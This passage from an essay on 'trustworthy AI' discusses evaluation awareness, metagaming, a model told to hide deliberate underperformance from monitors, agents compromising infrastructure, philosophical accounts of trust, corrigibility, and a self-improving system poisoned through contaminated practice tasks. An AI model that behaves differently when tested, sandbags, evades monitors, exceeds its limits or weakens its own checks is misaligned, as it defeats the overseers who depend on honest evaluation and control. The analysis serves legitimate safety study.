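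These studies show that awareness affects behaviour, but they don't give a value for d. They mainly count cases in which a model writes down its suspicion, and a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Written reasoning is incomplete evidence, and OpenAI's monitors missed deliberate underperformance when the company told GPT-6 Astra to hide it.

The Hugging Face agents behaved badly even though they knew they were in an evaluation. OpenAI calls this metagaming, in which a model reasons explicitly about how its training or evaluation works in order to obtain a higher reward. Awareness can therefore make a model seem better behaved in a test of conduct and worse behaved in a test of skill. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product.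 A developer that tested only the product would have seen almost none of this behavior.

Assessors can respond by making tests more realistic, suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, or studying records of real use. All three methods aim to raise d. Assessors can also rely less on testing in advance and more on monitoring. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is only weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of misconduct.

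### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, and a defender of "trustworthy AI" can use the distinction to argue that the word "trustworthy" already covers misalignment. The distinction goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him, but if he had slept in one day he would only have disappointed them, whereas a friend trusted with a secret can betray us. For Baier, to trust someone is to accept that they could harm us through ill will or a lack of goodwill, while not expecting them to.

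Later philosophers disagreed about what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Richard Holton held that trusting someone means relying on them and being ready to feel betrayed if they let us down. Katherine Hawley defined trust by commitments instead of feelings. In her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Onora O'Neill describes trustworthy people as honest as well as competent and reliable.

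This vocabulary works well for the recruiter's agent. An agent that misreads a CV is unreliable, while one that forges references is dishonest, even if it reliably delivers shortlists. A model that behaves well only when tested also lacks honesty. An official list based on this sense of trust would include honesty. The current lists don't, although under the HLEG guidelines AI should not deceive people.

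The main difficulty is that people may not be able to trust a machine at all. The ethicist Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI has neither the emotions nor the moral responsibility that trust requires, so people can only rely on it. Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers rejected the term when they responded to the 2018 draft, AlgorithmWatch in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. On Hawley's account, people can trust an AI model only if it can have commitments, and an instruction in a text box probably does not create one.

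One solution is to place the trust in the developers. The HLEG guidelines do this in part, since they say that trustworthiness has to extend to the people and processes around a system. OpenAI can betray the public's trust, for instance by hiding an incident, whether or not its models can. But this still leaves no term for the model's own conduct, which was the original problem.

The distinction is more useful without the psychology. A tester can define the property "behaves the same whether or not it appears to be under test" without deciding whether a machine can betray anyone. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 1% of 1,000 tasks that look like tests, and in 6% of the same tasks after the tester has removed every visible sign of testing. The gap of five percentage points measures a kind of dishonesty. This measurement depends on how well the tester hides the signs of testing, which will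 be harder with a more capable model.

### Value alignment and correction in self-improving systems

In their October 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues add some of the missing properties to the older ones. They still define trustworthiness as whether relying on a system is justified for its intended use, but their eight groups of requirements include value alignment and corrigibility. Value alignment means that the system's objectives and behaviour respect human goals and constraints instead of merely maximising a reward. Corrigibility means that the system cooperates when authorised people modify it or shut it down, instead of resisting or manipulating them. This requirement covers what the HLEG's oversight requirement leaves open. The ExploitGym agents clearly failed on value alignment, but their corrigibility is harder to judge because nobody tried to correct them until the end.

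Testing one version is not enough for the self-revising systems that the survey covers, because a change may pass to later versions. In one experiment, researchers gave a self-modifying system a contaminated set of practice tasks, and it responded by adding a standing instruction to skip checking that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

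The October definition doesn't fit this case well. An attacker who contaminates the practice tasks counts as an adversarial source, so the first version is arguably acting on an instruction. Several generations later, the system still acts on that instruction, although nobody gives it any more.

Pu and colleagues warn in their survey that when a system revises its improvement procedure, including the checks that a change has to pass, higher scores may reflect a change in what is measured. If 10% of versions misbehave and the revised checks catch 20% of them instead of 90%, the chance that a version with a clean record misbehaves rises from 1.1% to 8.2%, and the scores could improve at the same time. Pu and colleagues therefore hold that people outside the system have to authorise and review the change to the procedure. They also find that studies of systems that reuse a revised procedure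 focus more on capability gains than on whether limits survive and interventions work.

COMPL-AI had no definition or benchmark for corrigibility in 2024. There is now a usable definition, but corrigibility remains difficult to benchmark. The obvious test is to have staff tell the system to stop and see whether it does, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.
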